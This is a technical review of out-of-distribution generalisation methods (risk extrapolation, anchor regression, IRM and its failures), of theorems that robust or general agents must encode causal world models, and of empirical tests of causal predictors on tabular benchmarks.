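A causal predictor should make errors of the same size in every domain, so *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, which adds the variance in error between domains to the training objective.

Consider a predictor that gives X₂ a weight of b and X₁ a weight of 1 − b. Its error is

(1 − b)² + b²v,

which is a straight line in v. From the errors at v = 1 and v = 3, one can therefore calculate the error at v = 5 as twice the second minus the first. Minimising the larger of the two training errors gives X₂ a weight of ¼, and minimising the extrapolated error at v = 5 reduces that weight to ⅙. As the extrapolation goes further, the weight approaches zero and the predictor becomes causal.

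The method relies on errors being comparable across environments. If Y is noisier in one hospital than in another, the causal predictor has a larger error there, and a penalty on unequal errors pushes training away from that predictor. IRM allows for such differences in noise. But *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports the argument that risk extrapolation can handle covariate shift in cases where IRM fails.

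### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (2018) lets the user of a linear model choose a point between ordinary and causal prediction. It needs an anchor, a variable that nothing else in the model influences, such as the domain each example came from. With domains as the anchor, the squared error splits into a part from the average error in each domain, which is the predictor's bias there, and a part from variation around that average. Anchor regression multiplies the bias part by a number γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and a large γ forces the predictor to be nearly unbiased in every domain.

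Suppose v stays at 1, but X₂ is 1 unit too high in one training domain and 1 unit too low in the other. A predictor with weight b on X₂ and 1 − b on X₁ then has the objective

(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

which is smallest at b = 1/(2 + γ). The weight on X₂ is ⅓ in ordinary regression and ⅙ when γ = 4, and it approaches zero as γ grows.

The same formula is the worst-case error when X₂ can shift by up to √γ units, so setting γ = 4 protects against shifts twice as large as those in training. *Anchor regression* proves that this correspondence holds in general. A user with some idea of how large future shifts will be can choose γ accordingly, instead of protecting against unlimited shifts. According to *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023), protection against shifts lowers accuracy in the training distribution.

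The guarantee also doesn't require finding the causes. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that if the anchor directly affects Y or a hidden confounder, the data can't determine the true causal coefficients. Anchor regression still minimises the worst-case error over the matching class of shifts.

The protection covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produces. In the original example, the domains differ in the variance of X₂'s noise, not in its average. The average error is zero in every domain, so changing γ has no effect. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) develops a related method that also uses changes in noise. It shows that when there are hidden confounders, the true causal coefficients no longer satisfy some forms of invariance, and that interventions on Y worsen this problem.

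### Where invariant risk minimisation fails

The most serious theoretical criticism of IRM is *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). In their model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relationship with the label is the same in every domain, with environmental features, whose relationship with the label varies. The researchers assume unlimited data from each training domain, so none of the failures they find are due to small samples.

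When the mixing is linear, IRM's best solution uses only invariant features if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, it uses environmental features as well.

With only two training domains, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can favour a combination of environmental features that is stable in training but not elsewhere. Suppose feature A averages 1 for positive examples in the first domain and 2 in the second, feature B averages 2 and then 1, and both averages change sign for negative examples. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 for positive examples in both domains. If the noise is also the same, the sum has the same best weight in both domains and therefore passes IRM's test. Because the sum improves predictions in training, IRM's objective favours using it, even though both features could reverse in a new domain. A third training domain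 in which A and B both average 1 for positive examples would have shown that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 there.

Images may have thousands of environmental features, but few datasets have that many domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few domains, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

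Non-linear networks can fail in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only invariant features for inputs close to the training data, and every feature for all other inputs. Very few training examples are of the second kind, so IRM's penalty is tiny. In a domain far enough from the training ones, almost every input is of the second kind, and the network behaves like one trained with ERM. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough there, the network gets nearly every input wrong. The same constructions show that risk extrapolation and similar methods can also fail.

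The non-linear result shows that a bad solution exists and scores nearly the same as a good one on IRM's objective, but it doesn't show that training will find the bad one. To reach the bad solution, a network would have to learn two different rules and switch between them at the edge of the training data, and gradient descent may not tend to produce such networks. If that is why IRM succeeds, its success is partly due to the training process, since the objective by itself guarantees little.

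Some researchers have responded by trying to improve the methods. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, slightly change the penalty in risk extrapolation to address its lack of theory, and show that the new version can find an invariant predictor under certain conditions. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, argue that poor training explains some of the disappointing results. Earlier experiments on the coloured digits had computed each update from all 50,000 training images at once. With batches of about 1,000, the average accuracy of seven IRM variants rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and most of the differences between variants disappeared. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing in many domains, because a single test domain can make a predictor look more invariant than it is.

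Better training does not overcome the linear result, which applies even to IRM's best possible solution. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) instead study what is still achievable with few training domains. With so few, it is impossible to verify conditions that would guarantee generalisation, such as training domains that cover every combination of causal and spurious features. Methods that push towards these conditions can also discard information about the causal features, which Vuong and colleagues prove is necessary for generalisation. They suggest that combining several networks often works better than enforcing invariance because the combination is less likely to lose a useful feature.

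### When the causes must be learned from pixels or words

A table can list causal variables such as age and lung damage directly, but a photograph contains only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causation takes place between the photographed objects, not between the pixels. A model must therefore recover the causal variables before it can use them, a task called causal representation learning. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) describes a common approach that divides an image's hidden features into causal content, such as a digit's shape, and style, such as its colour.

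Data from a single domain may not determine this division. Suppose each image is a linear mixture of two hidden quantities, s for shape and b for background, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The quantities

(s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2

are also independent, with exactly the same distributions. Even unlimited images couldn't show which pair is the real one.

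A second domain can show which pair is real. If the variance of b rises to 4 there, s and b remain independent, but the other pair becomes correlated. If we assume that the real quantities are independent in both domains, we can rule out the false pair. Non-linear mixtures allow many more false answers, and ruling them out takes further assumptions or more varied data.

Vuong and colleagues give two conditions under which there is a representation that works in every domain. First, if two different sets of causal features can produce the same image, they must imply the same label probabilities. If shadows make a tumour and healthy tissue look identical, for instance, no method can tell them apart. Second, the training domains together must cover every value of the causal features. Even when both conditions hold, a learner may still fail to find the representation.

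It may also be unclear which kind of invariance to look for. A tumour influences the pixels of a tissue image but not the reverse, so a search for direct causes of the tumour among the image's features would find none. A feature can still be useful if its distribution given the label is stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues let the label generate the invariant features in their model, and note that one could equally well view the causation in the other direction. Stable relationships protect a predictor whichever way the causation runs, and causal reasoning helps by suggesting which relationships are likely to be stable.

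Text, too, can be either a cause or an effect of the label. The words of a comment influence whether a reader finds it offensive, whereas a patient's illness influences the words of a doctor's notes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates a theorem about predictors whose output would not change if some irrelevant attribute of the input, such as its source, had been different. If the label influences the input, such a predictor's output must be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. If the input influences the label, and the label and attribute are linked only by confounding, the output must be independent of the attribute across all examples.

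Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model discard useful information. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays than in those from the NIH, so a good detector should detect pneumonia more often at Mount Sinai. Requiring its output to have the same distribution at both hospitals would force it to ignore some signs of disease.

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to learn the right invariance condition from the data. They consider three causal structures, each with its own condition. Their method measures how badly a representation violates each condition while the network learns to predict the label. The correct condition should be compatible with good predictions and a wrong one should conflict with them, so training gradually shifts weight to the condition that is easiest to satisfy.

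The method provably identifies the correct structure given enough data, but only under restrictive assumptions. The true structure must be one of the three, the domains must act through hidden confounders without altering the link between input and label, and the training domains must differ in ways that distinguish the structures. Two hospitals with similar patients, scanners and diagnostic habits would provide little evidence about which structure is correct.

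## Must a system that adapts to any change have learned a causal model?

A correct causal model can help a system cope with new conditions. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a kind of converse, that a system which makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result holds for any architecture and training method, but it assumes a very demanding kind of robustness, which ordinary training may not produce.

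### Regret and local interventions

An agent, in this setting, is anything that makes a decision D in order to get a high utility U. A classifier counts as an agent, because its decision is a label and its utility is high when the label is right. The regret of a policy π is the expected utility it gives up compared with the best policy π* for the same conditions:

δ = E[U under π*] − E[U under π].

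A predictor can be invariant across domains without having low regret. The causal predictor in the worked example with X₁ and X₂ has the same error in every domain, but when v = 1 that error is 0.5 above the lowest possible, so its regret there is 0.5. The minimax argument favours one fixed rule that limits the worst-case error across domains, whereas Richens and Everitt ask what an agent needs to adjust well to each domain.

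"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" describes domains by local interventions. A local intervention replaces the value v of a variable with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. It might fix the variable at one value, add 10 to it, or swap yes and no. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with some probability, so adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of many small additions. One can define these changes without knowing the causal graph, which isn't true of all interventions. For example, an intervention can't make Y depend on X if Y already influences X, because the two would then cause each other.

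### The three theorems

The environment is a causal graph in which each variable Vᵢ has a probability distribution P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes. A variable is upstream of the utility if it influences the utility directly or through other variables. Richens and Everitt prove three results:

1. Exact recovery. The best policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and every P(vᵢ | paᵢ) for the variables upstream of the utility.
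2. Approximate recovery. If an agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its policies determine approximate probabilities P′ with |P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ). The error limit γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal links.
3. Sufficiency. Anyone with the true causal model can work out the best policy for every intervention. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the resulting regret is at most proportional to ε.

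The first two results hold for almost all environments. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as when a variable changes how widely Y varies but the utility depends only on Y's average. The theorems also exclude tasks in which one policy is best under every shift, because an agent could do well at them without learning anything about its environment.

Surprisingly, an agent's choices about a single decision contain enough information to determine even the causal links between variables the agent never observes.

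### Reading a probability from a bet

Suppose an agent bets on a binary variable Y and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probability p that Y = 1 is above one half, but an observer doesn't know its value. The observer describes a shift to the agent in which something forces Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. Y is then 1 with probability (1 − q)p, so the best bet flips from 1 to 0 when

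(1 − q)p = ½.

If the agent's bet flips at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The observer has learned this probability just by trying different values of q and recording the bets.

An observer can estimate p less precisely from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.02, it may choose either bet while (1 − q)p is between 0.49 and 0.51. The flip can then occur anywhere from q = 0.3625 to q = 0.3875, so the observer's estimate of p falls between 0.784 and 0.816. Halving the allowed regret roughly halves the error.

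The same method can detect a causal link. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example in which an agent bets on the value of A and an observer wants to know whether B influences A. With B fixed at 0, the agent bets that A = 0, and this bet flips when a further intervention forces A to 1 in 2/7 of cases. Both values of A are equally likely at that point, so without the further intervention the probability that A = 0 is 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7. With B fixed at 1, the same procedure gives 0.1. The probability changed with the value at which B was fixed, so B influences A. If A influenced B instead, fixing B would have made no difference to A.

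The full proof starts at the utility and works backwards through the causal graph. Once the observer knows how A depends on B, they can use bets on A to learn how B depends on its own causes, then repeat the process for those causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same step-by-step argument as the reason to expect such a theorem.

### Which shifts must the agent handle?

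The theorems assume that the agent receives an exact description of each shift. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that does well without the description could ignore it if given one. They are right, but the assumption also limits where the theorems apply. No agent can bet well at every value of q without knowing q, so an agent without the description can meet the theorems' condition only if its observations reveal the shift. A network that reads X-rays, for example, usually gets only the image, without a description of how the scanner has changed.

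An agent could try to infer the shift. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe a planner that keeps a probability for every combination of hidden state and possible shift, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. They prove that a mathematical property used by standard planning algorithms still holds, so those algorithms still apply. But their planner starts with a causal model and a list of possible shifts.

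Observations also may not be enough to identify the shift. Suppose a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time. Different interventions could produce this result. One would turn half of the tails into heads, and another would turn all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

The theorems also assume a very large set of shifts. A binary variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, fix it at 0 or fix it at 1. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations before counting mixtures of interventions, and the agent must do well under all of them, including those that change hidden variables. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but not the whole model. For instance, a tumour classifier that works on every new scanner may contain no information about what causes tumours.

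"Robust agents learn causal world models" gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does but can't experiment on the patients. To judge their risks well, the doctor must know how the diseases affected by the treatment relate to each other and to the symptoms. The theorem plausibly applies here, but few classifiers have to adapt to such a broad range of changes.

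### Decisions that change the environment

The original proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment in any way that matters for its utility. This is reasonable for a classifier, because labelling an X-ray doesn't change the patient's lungs. The proof doesn't cover robots or driverless cars, because their actions change their surroundings in ways that affect how well they do.

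*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption. In one example, a system controls a sprinkler and is rewarded if the grass is wet but penalized for using water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet, so the decision affects the utility partly by changing the environment. An observer can still recover the causal model from the best policies under different shifts. The result also applies to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment. In some multi-agent settings, one robust agent's policies are enough to work out the best policies for all the others.

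The extension in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, a workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), needs other assumptions in return. The observer must already know the utility function, the list of variables, the causal links immediately around the decision, and how the decision affects the variables it influences directly. The agent's policies must also be exactly optimal. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a further extension to agents with limited regret as work in progress.

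### Agents that can reach many goals

A related theorem concerns new goals in the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, in which action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability P. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. They assume that the agent can see the current state and that, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

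The proof again turns knowledge into a bet. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. It must try an action n times, and its first move commits it to one of two outcomes: either at most k of the tries will lead to s′, or more than k will. If n = 100 and a good agent switches from the second option to the first at around k = 30, the action leads to s′ about 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

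√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the error for a transition with P = 0.5 is at most 0.1 when the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.01 for 10,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate world model if it can pursue very long goals. An agent that only pursues immediate results need not contain one, because it can pick the best action without its choices revealing how likely that action is to work.

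Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the theorem's condition, because every agent failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents on random experience in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later work explains why average performance can be enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) analyses agents that sometimes choose at random. If one bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that picks the wrong one with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate. An average loss of 3% on such bets therefore means the agent chooses wrongly only 4% of the time. Nayebi also shows that agents that see only part of their environment must keep track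 of the differences in their past that matter for the predictions being tested. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but finds that the model that can be recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

Reaching new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new domains. Suppose two warning lights always come on together because one is wired through the other. An agent can plan just as well without knowing which light depends on the other, unless someone disconnects one of them. Richens and colleagues prove that the transition probabilities generally don't determine the direction of such links.

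An agent that can predict the effect of every action still can't answer some causal questions from those predictions alone. As Nayebi points out, such predictions don't determine what would have happened under a different action. For example, if two treatments each cure half of all patients, they might cure the same patients or entirely different ones.

### What follows for training

The theorems assume the agent is already robust. They don't show that training a network on more data, or with a simple reward, will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that training across many domains gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent can't learn one if the training data don't determine which model is correct.

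For example, unlimited pairs of X and Y from one domain determine their joint distribution, but usually not whether X influences Y or Y influences X. An agent that must adapt to interventions on either variable needs to know the direction of influence, and no training method can learn it from those pairs without further assumptions. Unlabelled values of X from a domain where Y has changed could help, because the distribution of X would usually change too if Y influences X.

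The theorems also put no condition on how the agent was trained, so they don't imply that developers need a causal training method such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM). A network trained by ordinary means on data from enough interventions could qualify. The causal model doesn't have to take the form of a graph either. A huge table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the first theorem, because one could calculate the graph from its entries. Richens and colleagues stress that their own result shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

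They do conclude that developers have less reason to avoid building explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. Building one in may make learning faster or planning easier, but the fact that every successful agent encodes a world model doesn't show that building it in is the best way to produce such an agent.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce causal models. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. The model had learned an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for board positions outside the training distribution. The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are also some evidence, because it found them by trying actions, and each action is an intervention.

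Failures are harder to interpret. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin wasn't robust to a change in the coin's position, but this failure alone doesn't prove that it had no model of the game. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can learn a good world model and still plan badly with it.

### Does it help to supply the causal graph?

A more direct test is to compare a network that is given a causal graph with one that has none. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) did this in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, using three simulated tasks for teams of agents: opening two doors in the right order, navigating without colliding, and passing each other in a narrow corridor. The networks learned to predict the next state from recordings of skilled agents.

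Such recordings can mislead a network. If two cars always set off together when a light turns green, the network may learn that one car's movement causes the other's. Ghosh and colleagues therefore replaced some of the experts' actions with random ones. They used statistical tests on the resulting data to estimate the simulator's causal graph, then weighted the network's inputs by the strength of the evidence for each link.

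Random actions made the largest difference. As their share rose, the estimated graphs became more accurate, and prediction errors under very different behaviour fell by up to a factor of about 100. Adding more recordings with the same share of random actions had little effect. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs generally predicted better, but there was no such correlation among models trained with the same share of random actions.

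When the agents could observe the whole environment, using the graph worked no better than training an ordinary network on the same data. The graph helped when the agents saw only part of the environment, and when the layout changed. A deliberately corrupted graph was worse than none. These results fit the view that a network mainly needs data containing interventions, and that a graph is useful when observations are incomplete.

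Random actions have costs, however. Ghosh and colleagues' error bound shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(Nσⁿ),

where N is the number of recordings, σ is the share of random actions and n is the number of agents. If 10% of actions are random, each extra agent requires ten times as many recordings to keep the same bound. Too much randomness also made some models transfer less well to altered environments. The researchers advise against using uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety system, since a real robot's mistakes can do damage.

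In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from causal structure. They added a module that arranges a network's internal features in a causal graph. In one test, they changed the state of a simulated system of three bodies attracted by gravity, for example by moving one of them, and the network had to pick the correct next image from a set of candidates. The module raised the share of correct first choices by an average of 102.5% across eight networks. In one of them, the share rose from 11% to 41%. Ordinary predictions stayed about as accurate as before.

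Part of this gain may have come from extra information. Ding and colleagues used the simulator's true state, where available, to train the causal module, whereas the original networks learned from images and actions. The test also covered the effects of specific interventions, where a causal model should help most. Ghosh and colleagues instead measured how well networks predicted under new behaviour and layouts. Random actions in the training data had already prepared the ordinary network for much of that.

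## Do causal predictors do better on real data?

On real datasets, predictors restricted to the likely causes of an outcome have usually been less accurate in new domains than ordinary predictors that use every recorded feature. Training methods designed to find invariant relationships have rarely beaten well-tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM). These results don't refute the theory, because its assumptions probably don't hold for most of these datasets. Some recent work suggests that causal knowledge is more useful for building features than for discarding them.

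### DomainBed and later comparisons

By 2020, many papers had reported methods that beat ERM on images from new domains, but the papers used different networks, tuned them differently and chose the final one by different rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing the final network.

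Each algorithm produces many candidate networks, so the results depend on the rule for choosing among them. One rule picks the candidate that does best on held-out images from the training domains. Another leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third uses images from the test domain, which makes the results look better than a user without such images could expect. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method with equal care, none was clearly better than ERM.

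The test sets may partly explain this result, since many benchmarks contain no shift that makes a model less accurate for relying on a spurious cue. But *TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) found much the same with tables of personal and medical data. Tables also allow a more direct test of the causal argument, because they have named columns, such as age and education, and researchers can look up what is known about each, whereas they can't list the causes of a label among an image's pixels.

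### Sixteen tasks with named features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's features using published research and, for two intensive-care tasks, help from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A wider class, "arguably causal", also included features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, and those that may both influence the outcome and be influenced by it.

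One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with domains defined by race. Four of the 25 features counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke counted as anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. Health insurance did too, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

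For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained models using gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones), several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for robustness. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also used five causal methods, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation. The main comparison included about 42,000 trained models.

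In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, allowing for sampling error. Predictors that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. The shift gap was significantly smaller in seven tasks when the model used all the features. It was smaller with the causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because the causal predictor gave everyone the most common label.

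The size of the difference varied a lot between tasks. For diabetes, everything from a constant guess to the best predictor scored about 83% in the new domain, with shift gaps of about −4 to −5 points. For predicting whether a worker earns at least $56,000, accuracy in the new region ranged from about 60% to 80%, with gaps of about −2 to −8 points. The causal features in the income task were age, sex, race and place of birth. Occupation, education and working hours were only arguably causal, so the causal predictor did not use them.

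Reddy and colleagues give average accuracies for eight of the same tasks, with the features sorted the same way. The table shows each method's accuracy in the new domains, averaged over five random choices of settings. Group DRO minimises the error in the training domain where it is highest.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
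| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal features did worst with every method. But with three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did better than the full set, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. This is only weak evidence that leaving out unlikely causes can help, because the differences are small and the settings were not tuned.

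### Were the shifts too mild?

The causal predictor's guarantee is about the worst case. In the earlier linear example, ignoring an effect of Y improved predictions only when the noise in that effect more than tripled. Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in simulations. They shifted the outcome, its causes, its effects, unrelated features or the confounders by up to 10 times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in the new domain except when a strong shift affected only the outcome's effects.

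The real tasks fit this account fairly well. Five of them include anti-causal features. Used alone, these features did no better than a constant guess in the old domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding them to the causal features raised accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, so they still carried useful information in combination with the causal features.

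Some shifts did cause large losses. For example, some models lost 20 to 40 points when predicting who has public health cover across domains that differ in disability status. But a large loss favours the causal predictor only if the features it discards are responsible for the loss.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why using all the features might be best. Suppose two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome in both. Under this condition, called covariate shift, the most accurate predictor for one domain is also the most accurate for the other. Boosted trees often come close to that predictor on tables with few features.

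For accuracy, an even weaker condition is enough, namely that the most likely label for each input stays the same. If people with certain features have a 70% chance of a high income in one region and a 60% chance in another, the best yes-or-no prediction is still "yes" in both. Many real changes in P(Y|X) may therefore leave the best predictions unchanged, although they would make a classifier's stated probabilities wrong.

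### Were important causes missing?

The theory requires the inputs to include every direct cause of the outcome, but the sets of causal features in these tasks surely did not. In each of the two intensive-care tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features were classed as causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the most common label. Predictors with so little information are a poor test of whether relying on causes is a good strategy.

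The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they give a fuller list of causes. They removed most of the causal sets' disadvantage, but did no better than the full sets. In the table above, moving from causal to arguably causal features raised the boosted trees' accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding all the other features raised it by only 0.3 more. In 15 of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, the arguably causal and full sets had indistinguishable shift gaps.

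Invariant causal prediction, which searches for sets of features with a stable relationship to the outcome, checks the theory's premises more directly. Nastl and Hardt could apply it to six tasks. In four, it rejected every set, meaning that no combination of recorded features had the same relationship with the outcome in all the training domains. Unrecorded causes would produce this result, as would changes in how the outcome comes about, such as different state rules for food stamps. However, when the dataset is large, the test can reject a set for differences too small to matter.

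In the fifth task, voting, the method found no causes. In the sixth, unemployment, it returned two features, but one of them, whether the person had worked in the past week, is a result of unemployment rather than a cause. Another search algorithm listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although the medical evidence Nastl and Hardt cite suggests the reverse. Discovering causes automatically did not make the causal approach succeed on these data.

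### Were the features sorted wrongly?

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably made some mistakes in sorting the features, so they checked how much a mistake could matter. They removed each causal feature in turn, and added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, none of these sets gave significantly more accurate predictions in the new domain than the full set.

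Judging by the random draws, subsets that beat the full set are not common, but a rare one could still exist. If 1% of the subsets had beaten the full set, the chance of missing all of them in 500 draws would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But the income task has 23 features and so about 8 million subsets, only one of which is the true set of causes.

The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will solve a problem in an online learning tool at the first attempt, with different schools as domains. Accuracy at new schools rose when the model's inputs left out the skill the problem tested, such as rounding numbers. The skill is about as clear a cause of success as any feature in the study. But the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones, so the model may have had too few examples of some skills to learn their effect correctly,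 even if that effect was the same at every school.

### Hidden confounders

Another explanation, from Reddy and colleagues, is that the distribution of hidden confounders changes between domains. This would violate the theory's assumptions and could also explain why features that are not causes are useful. They illustrate it with an example of Simpson's paradox.

Suppose a hidden quantity U is 0 in one training domain and 10 in another, and

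X = U + noise of variance 1,

Y = X − 2U.

Within each domain, raising X by 1 raises Y by 1. But X and Y both average 0 in the first domain, while X averages 10 and Y averages −10 in the second. The line that best fits the pooled data has a slope of −0.92.

In a new domain where U = 20, X averages 20 and Y averages −20. The pooled line predicts about −18.8 for an average case. A predictor fitted to the same data with the correct causal slope, Y = X − 10, predicts +10. Its slope correctly gives the effect of changing X, but the predictor doesn't account for the change in U. The pooled line is nearly right on average, though it ranks people within the domain in the wrong order.

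A better predictor also uses m, the average of X in the domain. Fitting it to the training data gives Y = X − 2m, which is correct for everyone in the new domain. This is a form of domain adaptation, because calculating m requires unlabelled data from that domain. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, adding such summaries of X recovered the true direction of the relationship. Adding a separate feature with information about U reduced the error further. IRM, risk extrapolation and Group DRO made the same mistake as ERM when they had only X.

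The remedy can also make predictions worse, because whether a domain's average is useful depends on why it has changed. If a new policy raises everyone's X by 10 in the first domain while U stays at 0, Y will average 10. The causal predictor is now the closest, at 0. The pooled line gives −9.6, and the formula with m gives −10 because it treats the policy as a change in U.

Some results from the real tasks fit this account. Nastl and Hardt found that removing some features with no obvious causal role significantly lowered accuracy in the new domain. In the income task, these features included marital status, health insurance through an employer and the year of the survey. For predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one such feature was the hospital. All of these plausibly carry information about circumstances the data don't record, such as a family's social position or the kinds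 of patient a hospital admits.

### How strong is the evidence for confounding?

Reddy and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, using mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Z be the features a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction and E the domain. They argue that if a hidden confounder influences both the inputs and the outcome, and the inputs either cause the outcome or result from it, then

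I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) − I(Z; Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information the features contain about the outcome within each domain, and the second is the part of that information the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn domain-specific relationships instead of one invariant relationship.

The equation is less general than this suggests. Whatever the causal structure, a prediction made from Z satisfies

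I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y) − I(Z; Y | Ŷ).

The two equations agree only if I(Z; Y | E) = I(Z; Y), that is, if the features are exactly as informative within domains as in the pooled data. The proof uses two inequalities that can both be true only in this case. Hidden confounding does not guarantee this equality, so the simulation supports the account better than the equation does.

The measurements on real data are also weak evidence. Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in eight tasks and found all four in each, as they would expect from a changing confounder. But a change in the population combined with a change in the rules could produce the same pattern. The estimates of concept shift are also too large to be right. In seven tasks they are between 1.88 and 2.13, but they can't exceed one bit, because a yes-or-no label contains no more information than that.

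The comparison of training methods leaves the cause open too. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces ERM's average with a maximum and minimises

max over training domains P of R(f; P).

During training, the method gives more weight to the domains with the highest current error. The error on any mixture of the training domains is a weighted average of the errors on each domain, so it cannot exceed the highest of those errors. The method therefore protects against changes in the proportions of the training domains, but offers no such guarantee for a domain unlike any of them.

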